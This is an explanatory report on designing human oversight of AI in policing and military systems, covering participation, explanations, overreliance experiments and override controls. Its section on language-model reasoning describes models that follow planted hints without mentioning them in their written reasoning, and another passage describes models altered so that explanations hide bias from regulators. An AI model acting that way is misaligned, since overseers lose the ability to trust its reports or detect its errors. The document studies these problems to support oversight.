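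The standard has two gaps that matter for security systems. It defines users as people who interact with the system, including those who operate it, maintain it or use its output. The passenger whose face the camera scans is only a "stakeholder". Designers should take account of stakeholders and identify their needs, but the standard's principle of active involvement throughout development applies to users. The cycle also starts after somebody has established that a system is needed. It can greatly improve the design of a watchlist camera, but it gives nobody a formal opportunity to object to the station having one.

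### Degrees of participation

Organisations use the word "participation" for arrangements that give people very different amounts of influence:

- Informing means telling people what the organisation will do. A sign at the station entrance informs passengers about the camera.
- Consulting means asking for their views while keeping the decision. The force might hold a public meeting about how long it should store faces that match nobody.
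- Designing together, or co-design, means that people work on the requirements and prototypes with the designers. They might draft the storage rule themselves and try out the form for challenging a stop.
- Holding a veto over the project means that it cannot go ahead without their agreement. This is a different power from an overseer's veto over a single output.

Giving participants more influence is not always better, since a police federation with a veto over every logging feature could block the records that protect the public. An organisation should tell participants clearly how much influence they have, because people who believe they are deciding will feel cheated when they learn they were only advising.

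Designers need different methods for involving operators than for involving affected communities. A police force knows who its operators are, can pay them to attend design sessions and can let them see confidential material. Operators can try a prototype on a simulated shift while designers time them and count their mistakes. Designers should interpret operators' feedback with some care, because operators may prefer whatever makes the shift easier and are not the people harmed by a wrongful stop.

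Nobody can know in advance whom a watchlist camera will misidentify. These people don't operate the system, so usability tests are of little use to them, and some will not enter a police building to talk about surveillance. Designers can reach them through community organisations, paid panels, defence lawyers and records of past complaints. They are also likely to ask first whether the police force should have the system at all. An organisation therefore has to approach them before it signs a contract, but it can usefully involve operators at any point.

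### An alert system for disabled people

*Ethical prompting* describes a design in which early choices affect both the intended users and anyone who later takes over the technology. When a wearable device detects a possible fall, it escalates in three stages. It first vibrates or plays a sound and asks the wearer to confirm that she needs help. If she does not respond within 10 to 15 seconds, it sends her identity, location and basic status to people nearby, such as relatives or carers. After a further delay (the article suggests two minutes), it connects to the emergency services and sends them her precise location, medical history and a few biometric readings.

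The wearer has a veto in the sense used earlier, because help comes unless she cancels it in time. This is sensible for someone who may be unconscious, but the right alert and time limit depend on the wearer. A deaf user needs the vibration, and a blind user needs the sound. Someone with a tremor may need more than 15 seconds to press "I'm OK", and if the device does not allow for that, it will call her daughter every time sitting down heavily sets it off. An engineer with steady hands could test the device for weeks without noticing a problem that disabled users would probably notice on the first day.

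The same components can serve a military command post. The first prompt goes to a soldier through a bone-conduction speaker, which doesn't reveal his position. The second message goes to combat medics and unit leaders, and the third to an operations centre, which can send medics, an evacuation drone or security forces.

Rescuing a wounded soldier is a good use of the technology. But the article warns that, in a war or an emergency, data on who cannot respond, where they are and what is medically wrong with them could also help an authority to track disabled people, restrict their access to resources or even select them as targets.

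Users who took part in the design could have asked for limits on this reuse. The device could send its location only once an alert begins, and the service could delete the record when the alert ends. Medical history could stay on the device unless the wearer chooses to share it. The contract could forbid the operator from passing data to another agency, and the software could notify wearers whenever someone adds a new recipient. Each limit has a drawback. A paramedic without the medical history may lose time, for example, so users would have to decide whether the added privacy justifies the delay. The limits would also do more to protect wearers' data than to stop armies from copying the system, since any army can buy accelerometers and write its own escalation rules.

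*Ethical prompting* is a theoretical article that reports no prototype, no trial and no consultation with disabled people, and its time limits are illustrative. Its claim that such a system would minimise both false alarms and missed emergencies is therefore a hypothesis. The article shows how easily a design can move between settings, but provides no evidence that participation would have made the move safer.

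### What happened when operators took part

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* provides some direct evidence on how people oversee an AI and then design their own tools for doing so. It reports on four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists, all of whom had experience marking students' work. In the first session, each group had 20 minutes to check a language model's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. In the second session, the participants built paper prototypes of the interface they would have liked.

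At first, most of the markers re-marked the answers by hand and compared their marks with the AI's, rather than overseeing the system. They later described this as inefficient and frustrating. On reflection, they preferred to check a subset, such as answers with zero or full marks, or the work of students who might fail because of a marking error. Some also proposed checking whichever answers were easiest or most enjoyable, which is a less reassuring way to choose.

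The researchers identified four needs: to understand one's role, to understand the AI, to make a meaningful contribution, and to have contact with other people and with the AI. The prototypes addressed these with filters for borderline cases, confidence scores, progress bars and a place to share odd answers with colleagues. Two groups left out an accept-or-reject button for each answer because it drew them back into marking. The researchers combined the results with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve design considerations on topics such as variety, feedback, autonomy and workload.

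Participation clearly changed these designs, since few engineers would have thought of removing the "accept" button. But nobody tested whether the prototypes helped people catch more errors, and the students, who would bear the consequences of those errors, did not take part in the design. Some of the participants' requests could make oversight worse. One group wanted a dancing penguin to represent the AI, and the researchers warn that human-like features may encourage bias and over-reliance. Unlike policing, marking exams is rarely urgent. An interface with no decision on individual cases would be unsuitable for face recognition, where a single unchecked match can lead to an arrest.

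The US Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) provides evidence on a far larger scale. IVAS was a headset based on Microsoft's HoloLens that showed soldiers maps, night vision and the view from their weapon sights. It was more a display than an AI system, but it was meant to change how soldiers see and decide, and the Army involved them heavily. Shephard Media's *IVAS programme has made major progress, says US Army Chief of Staff* gives the totals at one stage as over 30 test events, more than 1,000 soldiers and nearly 100,000 hours of feedback.

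The most informative trial took place at Fort Bragg in June 2022. According to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an annual-report entry from the Pentagon's operational test office, an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its existing equipment, and was more successful with the existing equipment. Soldiers working in pairs on a live-fire range hit fewer targets with IVAS and engaged them more slowly. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headache, eyestrain or neck strain. Soldiers also complained that they could not tell friend from foe.

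The press has reported a figure of 80% from the same trial, which is the share of affected soldiers whose discomfort began within three hours, not the share of all soldiers who felt ill. The figure comes from a report that the Pentagon did not publish, and C4ISRNET's *Microsoft's mixed reality goggles left troops with headaches* (2022) relays Bloomberg's account of it. A year later, DOT&E stated that it could not determine whether IVAS 1.0 was operationally effective, because the version tested did not represent the one the Army planned to mass-produce.

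The soldiers' complaints led the Army to change its fielding plan and order a redesign after the trial, which it had already postponed by about nine months to fix earlier faults. But in December 2020 it had obtained permission to buy up to 10,000 headsets, and it bought nearly that many. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that they do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, apart from some that the Army may use for testing. The Army told Task & Purpose (*The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*) that it had decided not to field them because of soldiers' feedback and poor reliability, but it made that decision after the purchase. The programme cost about $1.8 billion.

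The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) identified the underlying problem two months before the Fort Bragg trial. Testers surveyed soldiers and used the answers to improve the headset, but programme officials never defined the minimum level of user acceptance it had to reach, and Army policy did not require them to. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment that soldiers might not want to use. According to the full report, the Army asked the auditors to replace "define" with "explain" in their recommendation for clear measures of user acceptance, but they refused.

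A pass mark agreed before the trial would have let the soldiers' answers stop the purchase. There was none, and each bad result led to another version. The last version, IVAS 1.2, is still disputed. Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026) quotes congressional auditors who found that it did not adequately fix the weight and the poor performance in low light. The Army says that it improved the low-light sensor sufficiently but could not afford to produce the headset at scale. No trial will settle the dispute, because the Army cancelled the one planned for April 2025 and DOT&E reports that the Army does not intend to test, produce or field any version. The programme may therefore have ended as much because of its price as because of the soldiers' participation.

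### What happened when communities took part

There is less evidence on affected communities, and much of it concerns bodies that speak for the public rather than people on whom police have used a system. The best-documented British example is the data ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police and the elected commissioner who oversees the force. *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022) calls it an ongoing experiment in scrutinising AI projects that the police propose to use in real operations. In the terms above, the force consults the committee, which has no veto.

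*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the committee after five years. The researchers reviewed documents and interviewed committee members, police officers, data scientists and community representatives, according to the University of Northampton's *Northampton researchers help set the course for ethical use of artificial intelligence*. They found that the committee had supported operational policing without impeding it, and had led to more responsible use of AI.

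That finding addresses police concerns that ethical review will obstruct their work, but it is less reassuring to anyone who thinks review should sometimes do so. The introduction to an article by Oswald in *Bridging the gap* makes clear that the evaluation's lead author chairs the committee, so the evaluation is not independent. Interviews can show that participants believe a committee improved a project, but not what the force would have done without it.

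One project that came before the committee, a model for predicting serious violence, did end. In 2020 its developers found a coding error in the training data, and the project did not continue in that form. It is hard to credit participation with this, because the error had already made the model's results unusable. The committee contributed by publishing its papers, which let outsiders learn about a failure that a police force might otherwise have kept to itself.

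Some American cities let elected politicians stop the police from acquiring surveillance technology. Under ordinances that civil-liberties groups began promoting as a package in 2016, a police department typically has to publish a proposed policy and an impact report, attend a public hearing and get the city council's approval before it acquires the technology. Some cities also have a privacy board of residents and specialists that advises the council.

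These arrangements have stopped or reduced some systems. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance banned city departments from using face recognition. In 2014, public opposition led Oakland's council to limit a planned citywide surveillance centre to the port, and the city's privacy commission grew out of that dispute. But the Oakland result owes more to a political campaign than to a formal procedure, because the campaign came before Oakland's ordinance. In San Diego, the privacy board recommended in 2023 that the council reject a network of streetlight cameras with number-plate readers, but the council approved the network anyway. San Francisco's voters loosened their city's rules in 2024, allowing police to begin using some new technology before the city's legislature has approved a policy for it. Voters are also a community, and a majority of them may accept surveillance whose errors fall mainly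 on a minority.

For the European project AP4AI (Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence), Europol, the EU's police agency, and a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University surveyed members of the public in 30 countries about police use of AI and how the police should answer for it. The answers informed a set of general principles for police forces. The survey reached many people who would never attend a council hearing, but it concerned no particular product, so it could not change or stop one. Someone may favour AI that finds missing children and still object to a camera outside her mosque, and a survey about police AI in general cannot settle whether that camera is acceptable.

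### Settled decisions, secrecy and people abroad

Critics object that participation can legitimise a decision that an organisation has already made. The San Diego case lends this some support, because a council that overrules its privacy board can still say it consulted the board. IVAS does too, because 100,000 hours of feedback made the programme look attentive to its users while the Army bought headsets they did not want. Oswald (2023), writing to the British government on behalf of the West Midlands committee, argued that ethical review should be part of developing or buying technology, with adequate resources and the backing of senior leaders. The timing matters most, because an objection raised before a purchase can save money, but after the purchase it mostly threatens to waste what has been spent.

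An organisation can also publish in advance what result would make it stop, and commit to answering every recommendation in writing and letting participants publish their dissent. If it will do none of these things, people have good reason to decline to take part. They may still have reason to accept, because a camera that is certain to be installed may do less harm if somebody has argued about where it points.

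Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. A police force will not tell a public meeting which suspects it is looking for, and an army will not publish the weaknesses of a targeting aid. But much of what communities need to know is less sensitive. They can discuss who may be put on a watchlist, what error rate is tolerable and how long the force keeps the images without seeing any names. DOT&E put its findings on the headset's vulnerability to cyber attack and jamming in a classified annex, but published the complaints about nausea and poor night vision. For the remaining secrets, a government can give security clearance to a few outside representatives. This allows real scrutiny, but the representatives cannot tell the people they represent what they have seen, so those people have to trust them.

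People whom a foreign military may target are the hardest to involve. An army preparing for a war cannot hold workshops in the towns it might bomb, and residents who answered its questions could be in danger from their own side. They also have no vote in the country that builds the system.

Stand-ins for affected communities can supply some of the missing knowledge. Refugees and emigrants from a region can explain that families sleep on the roof in summer, or that men carry rifles at weddings. Aid workers know which unmarked buildings serve as clinics. Civilian-harm specialists, who investigate past strikes and advise commanders on how to avoid the same mistakes, can turn such facts into test cases for a targeting aid. ISO 9241-210 allows for this arrangement in its guidance that a design team may need either stakeholders or people who can represent their perspectives.

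Its warning about expert inspectors probably applies here too: the less a stand-in's experience resembles that of the people she represents, the less an organisation should rely on her judgement. An emigrant who left ten years ago may not know where the clinics are now. Stand-ins also depend on the institution that employs them, and the Pentagon has cut its own civilian-harm teams. Most importantly, stand-ins can provide information that may help an army make fewer mistakes, but they cannot consent on behalf of the people under its drones.

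## Giving the overseer explanations that expose errors

Even a carefully designed system will produce some wrong outputs, and the overseer has to recognise them. According to Gaube and colleagues, her success depends on how detectable the errors are, how well she can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. They add that explanations and displays of uncertainty may be necessary for effective oversight. But an explanation helps an overseer only if it lets her tell wrong outputs from right ones. An explanation that helps a developer repair the software, or one that the law entitles an arrested person to receive, may not do that.

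### One wrong classification, explained in five ways

Suppose a drone photographs a lorry carrying irrigation pipes beside a farm depot. Software classifies the lorry as a mobile rocket launcher, and an analyst must approve or reject that label before it reaches the staff who choose targets.

A feature attribution shows which parts of the input influenced the output. One common method hides small patches of the picture one at a time and records how far the "launcher" score falls. A heat map then marks the most influential patches in red. Here the pipes are red, so the analyst learns that the software relied on long parallel tubes, which seems sensible and gives her no reason for suspicion. If the red fell on the depot's roof instead, she would learn that the software had used the wrong part of the picture. But when the software uses the right part and still gets the answer wrong, the heat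 map looks just like the one for a real launcher.

Similar examples are pictures from the training data that the software treats as closest to the new one, shown with their labels. The analyst sees four launchers. If she looks closely, she may notice that their tubes sit on a hinged frame, while the ones in her picture lie loose on a flat bed. She might also ask for the closest civilian vehicles and find that the training data contains no lorries carrying pipes. That would be a strong reason to doubt the label, but she will miss it if the screen shows only the four launchers.

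A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. The label might switch to "cargo lorry", for example, if the tubes were a metre shorter. The analyst now knows that length matters, and she can estimate it by comparing the tubes with the cab. Length may not be enough to identify the vehicle, because irrigation pipes can be as long as launch tubes. With images, the smallest change that flips a label may also be a faint change to scattered pixels that means nothing to a person.

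A confidence score of 91% is calibrated if about 91 of every 100 outputs with that score are right. The score tells the analyst how often such outputs are wrong, but not which ones. Calibration also holds only under conditions like those of the test. If the developer tested the software in a desert, a score of 91% is a poor guide to its accuracy near irrigated fields.

Source provenance is the record of where the input came from and what has happened to it since. It might show that the photograph is nine days old and that the map entry calling the site a "military depot" dates from 2015. Provenance doesn't explain how the classifier works, but it gives the analyst something to do, because a newer photograph or a call to someone who knows the district might answer the question. Old data reportedly led to deaths in the strike on Minab in Iran.

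Researchers have studied these five unevenly. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, note that most research on explainable AI has focused on feature-based explanations. The evidence about highlighting is therefore much better than the evidence about counterfactuals. None of the experiments described below tested provenance.

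### Faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the output, and persuasive if it makes people more willing to accept that output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and a designer who asks users whether they like an explanation will mostly learn how persuasive it is.

The analyst's technical colleagues could test the heat map for faithfulness by digitally erasing the pipes and running the classifier again. If the launcher score stays near 91%, it did not depend on the pipes and the map was wrong. An outside inspector may find this harder. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) showed that a developer can retrain a model so that its explanations change dramatically while its accuracy barely falls. In the paper's example, a lazy developer leaves the bias in an income-prediction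 model and alters the model so that its explanations no longer show it. A regulator who has neither the original model nor the training data cannot detect the change. The same trick would work for a vendor selling a targeting aid or a face-recognition system to a government.

If the pipes did drive the score, the heat map is faithful but still makes a wrong label look reasonable. So the analyst also needs an explanation that looks different when the output is wrong, or that she can quickly check against something else.

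### Experiments on explanations and reliance

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed early studies that seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions. In those studies, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together, so participants could raise their scores simply by agreeing with the AI more often. An explanation could therefore have appeared to help even if it was merely persuasive.

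Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. After screening, about 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer.

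On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right, the AI got 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%. Adding highlights gave 88%, which was not significantly different, and explanations brought no significant gain over showing only the answer and confidence on the other two tasks either. These averages don't show that, on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious.

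The logic questions show that an explanation can be persuasive without being faithful to the model's reasoning. No automated method could produce reasonable explanations for them, so the researchers adapted some from a preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong options themselves. These explanations had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers, but they still misled people when the model was wrong.

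Showing people the whole model can fail for another reason. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices. Most had help from a simple formula. Some could see how much it added for each bathroom and square foot, while others saw only its prediction. The test included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula badly overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom.

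In the first experiment, people who could see a formula with only two factors were best at guessing what it would predict. But when the formula overpriced an odd apartment, people who could see its workings gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment.

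Two later experiments support that suspicion. In one, participants estimated every price before they learned that a model existed, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. This result is only suggestive, because the earlier experiments had also asked people to guess the model's prediction, which may have anchored them to it. In the other, a cleaner test, about half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw it moved further from the inflated price, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. For the lorry, the equivalent warning would be that the training data contains few vehicles like this one. But the researchers knew which apartments were unusual, while a working system would need a second piece of software to detect unusual cases, and that software would miss some.

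### Making people think, or making checking easy

A good explanation helps only if the overseer examines it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people engage with explanations. The first, a judgment-first interface, made people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, then let them revise their own. The second hid the AI's suggestion until they asked for it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

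The analysis covered 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI was correct about 75% of the time. When it picked the wrong ingredient, people with ordinary explanations followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the three forcing designs, so the hit rate, as defined earlier, rose from 36% to 52%. People who rejected the AI's choice did not always find the right ingredient. When the AI was wrong, people found the right one 8% of the time with ordinary explanations and 27% with the forcing designs, compared with 49% for people with no AI.

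Counting meals with right and wrong suggestions together, people identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% without them. The designs also made people less likely to accept good suggestions. A police force might still want that trade-off if it considers a wrongful arrest worse than a missed lead. The experiment doesn't show that judgment-first is the best of the three designs, because their results did not differ significantly.

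The benefit also depended on the person. On the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding mental work did significantly better when the suggestion was wrong. An organisation can't assume that an interface will make every reviewer think equally hard.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues were more optimistic. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and that earlier explanations had failed because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. Across five studies, 731 online workers decided which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

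Highlighting made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers on small and medium mazes. It reduced these errors on large mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50, because following a line is much easier than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same path but were tedious to check, and they worked no better than no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but it was tested on only 15 people in an exploratory study. In a study with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze paid 50 cents instead of one cent.

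This is the best evidence that explanations can expose errors, but the mazes were unusually favourable because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible illegal move. The heat map on the lorry shows the analyst no comparable error. An explanation closer to the maze's would overlay the photograph with the outline of the launcher the software had identified, so that she could see whether the frame and hinges were there.

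### What the recent reviews add

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles on classification tasks. In a comparison of 4,589 participants, people given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help. But in a comparison of 7,706 participants, explanations added only a small gain over AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small gain may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference, so buyers have little reason to pay extra for counterfactuals over heat maps. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles had found a positive effect overall, and Haag's larger analysis shows that much of the benefit comes from having AI advice at all.

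In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suggest that the results were disappointing because most experiments give people no chance to learn. They re-analysed 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two combined. The typical study had 30 trials and no practice, and only ten studies gave feedback on which answers were right.

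The analysis compares the combination with whichever of the two did better alone, measuring the difference in Hedges' g (roughly, standard deviations). With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (g = 0.30), but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways.

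In the beer-review experiment, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and they beat both the AI and unassisted people. But they did equally well with a confidence score alone, so feedback may help people use any signal of reliability, with or without an explanation.

Feedback is also scarce in some of the most important work here. An officer who stops a passenger can usually check the passenger's papers and learn within minutes whether the match was wrong. An analyst may never find out what was on the lorry, and if it is destroyed, the report may record it as a launcher. Her organisation could let her practise on archived pictures with known answers, including many of farm vehicles.

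### Tests with military, intelligence and police users

All four of the main experiments used online workers doing everyday tasks or puzzles. The best-known military research on explanations was the explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, from 2017 to 2021. It paid university and company teams to develop explanations for people analysing data such as images or supervising autonomous systems. The teams ran many user studies, but most of the participants were also members of the public recruited online. The programme produced many techniques but did not settle whether explanations help serving personnel catch more errors in operations.

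Very few published tests involve soldiers, intelligence analysts or police officers, so any claim that an explanation feature makes a targeting aid or a face search safer is mostly extrapolation and could overstate or understate the benefit. A trained analyst knows what a launcher looks like, and the maze study suggests that people check more when the stakes are higher. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that domain experts might behave differently from their participants. But experts take mental shortcuts too. Buçinca and colleagues borrowed their forcing designs from medicine, where studies indicate that checklists and diagnostic pauses improve doctors' accuracy more than teaching them about bias does.

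The experiments may also make vigilance look easier than it is. Their AI was wrong in 16% to 35% of cases, and participants worked for less than about half an hour. An analyst whose software errs once in 200 pictures has far fewer reminders that it can be wrong.

### A language model's account of its own reasoning

A large language model can write a fluent, seemingly ideal explanation that omits evidence its answer depended on. Suppose the analyst gives a model the photograph and some background documents. The model labels the lorry a launcher and cites the parallel tubes, the reinforced chassis and the nearby tree cover. One of the documents, an old report, describes the depot as a "suspected launch site". Without that report, the model would have answered "cargo lorry", but its written reasoning doesn't mention the report.

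This can happen because the text is another output of the model and need not describe the numerical calculations that produced the answer. Training rewards correct answers and text that people approve of, and a model can produce both without accurately describing how it reached its answer. If it writes the explanation after the answer, the text may only be a plausible argument for what it has already said. Reasoning written before the answer is more informative, since the model uses it as input for what follows, but it can still leave out something important. Researchers have planted hints in test questions and found that models often follow a hint without mentioning it.

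In 2026, the leading developers broadly regard a model's written reasoning as useful for monitoring it, but not as a complete or reliable record of how it reached an answer.

The analyst can still check the claims in the model's written reasoning. If the reinforced chassis it mentions isn't in the photograph, she has found an error. She can also run the model again without the old report. If the label changes, she has learned that the report influenced it, which the written reasoning didn't show.

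### Design choices that the evidence favours

Showing the age and source of the data is the easiest improvement to make. The evidence for it is indirect and comes from the apartment experiment, where a warning about the case helped people more than details of the model did. Users need only a second or two to read the date of a photograph. The organisation has the harder job of keeping these records accurate as files pass between agencies. Users will probably accept the display, but if it flags half the pictures as old, they will learn to ignore it.

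Calibrated uncertainty is also quick to read, and in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people did as well with a confidence score alone as with a score and any explanation. The researchers first had to correct the poorly calibrated scores from their review classifiers. An organisation would have to repeat that work with fresh, labelled data whenever the system moves to a new region or camera. Every AI-assisted group in that study saw a confidence score, so the study is weak evidence that the score itself helps. In the meal experiment, a message about the AI's uncertainty brought no significant improvement over a plain explanation. On the beer reviews, 57% of people found the AI's help useful when they saw only its confidence, compared with 70% when the screen also highlighted phrases that a person had chosen, including a counter-argument whenever the AI's confidence was low. The second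 group was not significantly more accurate, so a buyer who relies on user satisfaction may choose the wrong product.

The evidence for making independent checks quick is strongest where errors leave a visible trace. The analyst's screen could put the latest photograph next to the older one, include a tool for measuring the tubes, and open the site's records with one click. It could also list the objects the software is known to misidentify, so that she can concentrate on its weak points, as the exam markers in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* preferred to do. Each check adds seconds or minutes to a case, and linking the databases can be expensive. User acceptance should be less of a problem, since participants in the last maze study valued explanations more when they were easier to understand.

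Asking for the human judgment first takes the most time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task before she sees the software's answer. This removes much of the time saving that justified buying the software. Even a 30-second pause on each of 200 pictures adds 100 minutes to a shift. In the meal experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex, and people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Complaints from users are therefore weak evidence that such a design is failing. Asking first also keeps reviewers in practice and records what they thought before the software could influence them.

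The extra time needed to get the human judgment first is reasonable for an arrest or a planned strike, where there are few cases and each one matters. For a stream of routine images, an organisation could ask for that judgment on a random sample and on anything the software flags as unusual. This method does not help the control-room officer at the station, who has only eight seconds to review a match.

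## Building override, stop and fallback functions

The control-room officer at the station may recognise within eight seconds that a match is wrong, but that helps the passenger only if the officer's "reject" button cancels the alert before her colleagues reach him. Designers must therefore decide which controls people get, how fast each one works and what the system does after someone uses it.

### Five kinds of intervention

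Suppose a police drone is automatically following a man through a park, and its operator sees that he is not the robbery suspect it was meant to follow. She could tell the software to stop tracking him, switch it to the right man, fly the drone herself or make it land. If the mistake keeps happening, the force could ground every drone of that type. The times in the table are reasonable guesses for this example.

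| Intervention | Who may use it | How fast it must act | State it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | Operator | A second or two | The drone hovers and follows nobody, but may pick the same man again |
| Correct the output | Operator | A few seconds | The drone follows someone else, who bears the error if she is wrong |
| Take manual control | A trained pilot | Under a second once she moves the controls | The drone depends entirely on her skill and the radio link |
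| Halt the system | Operator, her supervisor or a safety officer at the scene | Seconds to respond, perhaps a minute to land | The drone is on the ground and the suspect may get away |
| Withdraw it from service | A senior officer or a regulator | Hours | No drone of this type flies until someone approves its return |

It makes sense for a force to let many people stop the drone but only a few restart it. An unnecessary landing in a park does little harm, but whoever restarts the drone has to know why it stopped. A named person also needs to be responsible for withdrawing the drone from service, because an operator who rejects the same error every night may assume that somebody else has reported it.

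Manual control creates a risk that a person and a machine will give conflicting commands. In 1994, the crew of China Airlines Flight 140 tried to continue a landing while the autopilot was set to abandon it. The autopilot kept working against the crew's inputs, and the conflicting commands made the aircraft stall and crash. Engineers later reprogrammed that autopilot so that pilots could always override it.

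### Whether there is time to intervene

An intervention takes five steps. A person must detect that something is wrong, understand what is happening and decide what to do. Her command must then reach the system, and the system must respond. She prevents the harm only if

detection + understanding + decision + transmission + response < T

where T is the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment when the harm becomes irreversible. A better stop button shortens only the last two steps.

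In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an automatic gun protects a base against attack drones and fires unless its operator objects. Its software has mistaken an air-ambulance plane for a drone. The radar detects the plane 2,500 metres away, and the gun will fire when the distance falls to 500 metres. At 50 metres per second, the plane covers the 2,000 metres in between in 40 seconds. The operator needs 5 seconds to notice the alert, 12 to check the track against a camera and a list of expected flights, and 5 to decide. Her command takes 2 seconds to reach the gun, which takes 1 more to lock so that it can't fire. Stopping the gun therefore takes 25 seconds, which leaves 15 to spare.

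If a ridge hides the plane until it is 1,500 metres away, T falls to 20 seconds and the gun fires 5 seconds before her veto takes effect. If the plane is also a faster type, flying at 100 metres per second, T falls to 10 seconds. She could still press the button in time by skipping the check and the decision, since the other steps take 8 seconds. But she would not know what the object was, and would stop the gun from firing at real drones just as readily. Her veto would then be nominal, because it could not separate right shots from wrong ones.

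Requiring approval to fire instead of allowing a veto would not create more time. If the 10 seconds ran out, the gun would hold its fire, which would save the plane but let a real drone through. The designer could instead try to lengthen T with a second radar behind the ridge, or have ambulance flights use an agreed corridor so that most of the checking happens before the alert. She could also move the point of no return, for example by using a missile that the crew can destroy in flight, which gives them until impact rather than until launch.

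The designer should plan for slow responses as well as average ones. If the operator takes 25 seconds on average but 45 on a bad night, a 40-second window will sometimes be too short.

Many studies of automated driving have measured how long people take to resume control. In a typical experiment, a driver in a simulator reads or plays a game while the car drives itself, then hears an alarm and has to take over. In reviews of these studies, the average time from the alarm to the first steering or braking is roughly two to three seconds. Averages in individual experiments range from under one second to almost 20, and some drivers take more than 20 seconds when nothing forces them to hurry. Drivers tend to respond faster when the danger is close, when the alarm makes a sound or vibrates, and when they have already practised a takeover. Holding a phone slows them down.

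These figures probably overstate how well a human overseer would perform. The driver doesn't have to detect the problem herself because an alarm does it for her, and she already knows where the brake is. Touching the brake also doesn't show that she has understood the traffic around her. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system for over 35 years, doubts that drivers will take over quickly and smoothly in unusual situations. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he quotes an Army general's description of a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and warns of the same loss of readiness that Bainbridge described in operators of automated plants.

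### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and incoming ballistic missiles. A single switch determines whether the crew must authorise each engagement (semi-automatic mode) or the system fires unless the crew halts it (automatic mode). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen.

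Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's uncritical reliance on automatic operation. In the Tornado's case, though, the crew decided to launch, rather than just failing to veto an automatic launch. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the software classified the descending aircraft as a type of missile that homes in on radars, and the crew then launched, with about a minute to decide. The Cove's *Lessons Learned Blue Blue Air Defence Capabilities*, an Australian Army article, puts the time from classification to the Tornado's destruction at three minutes.

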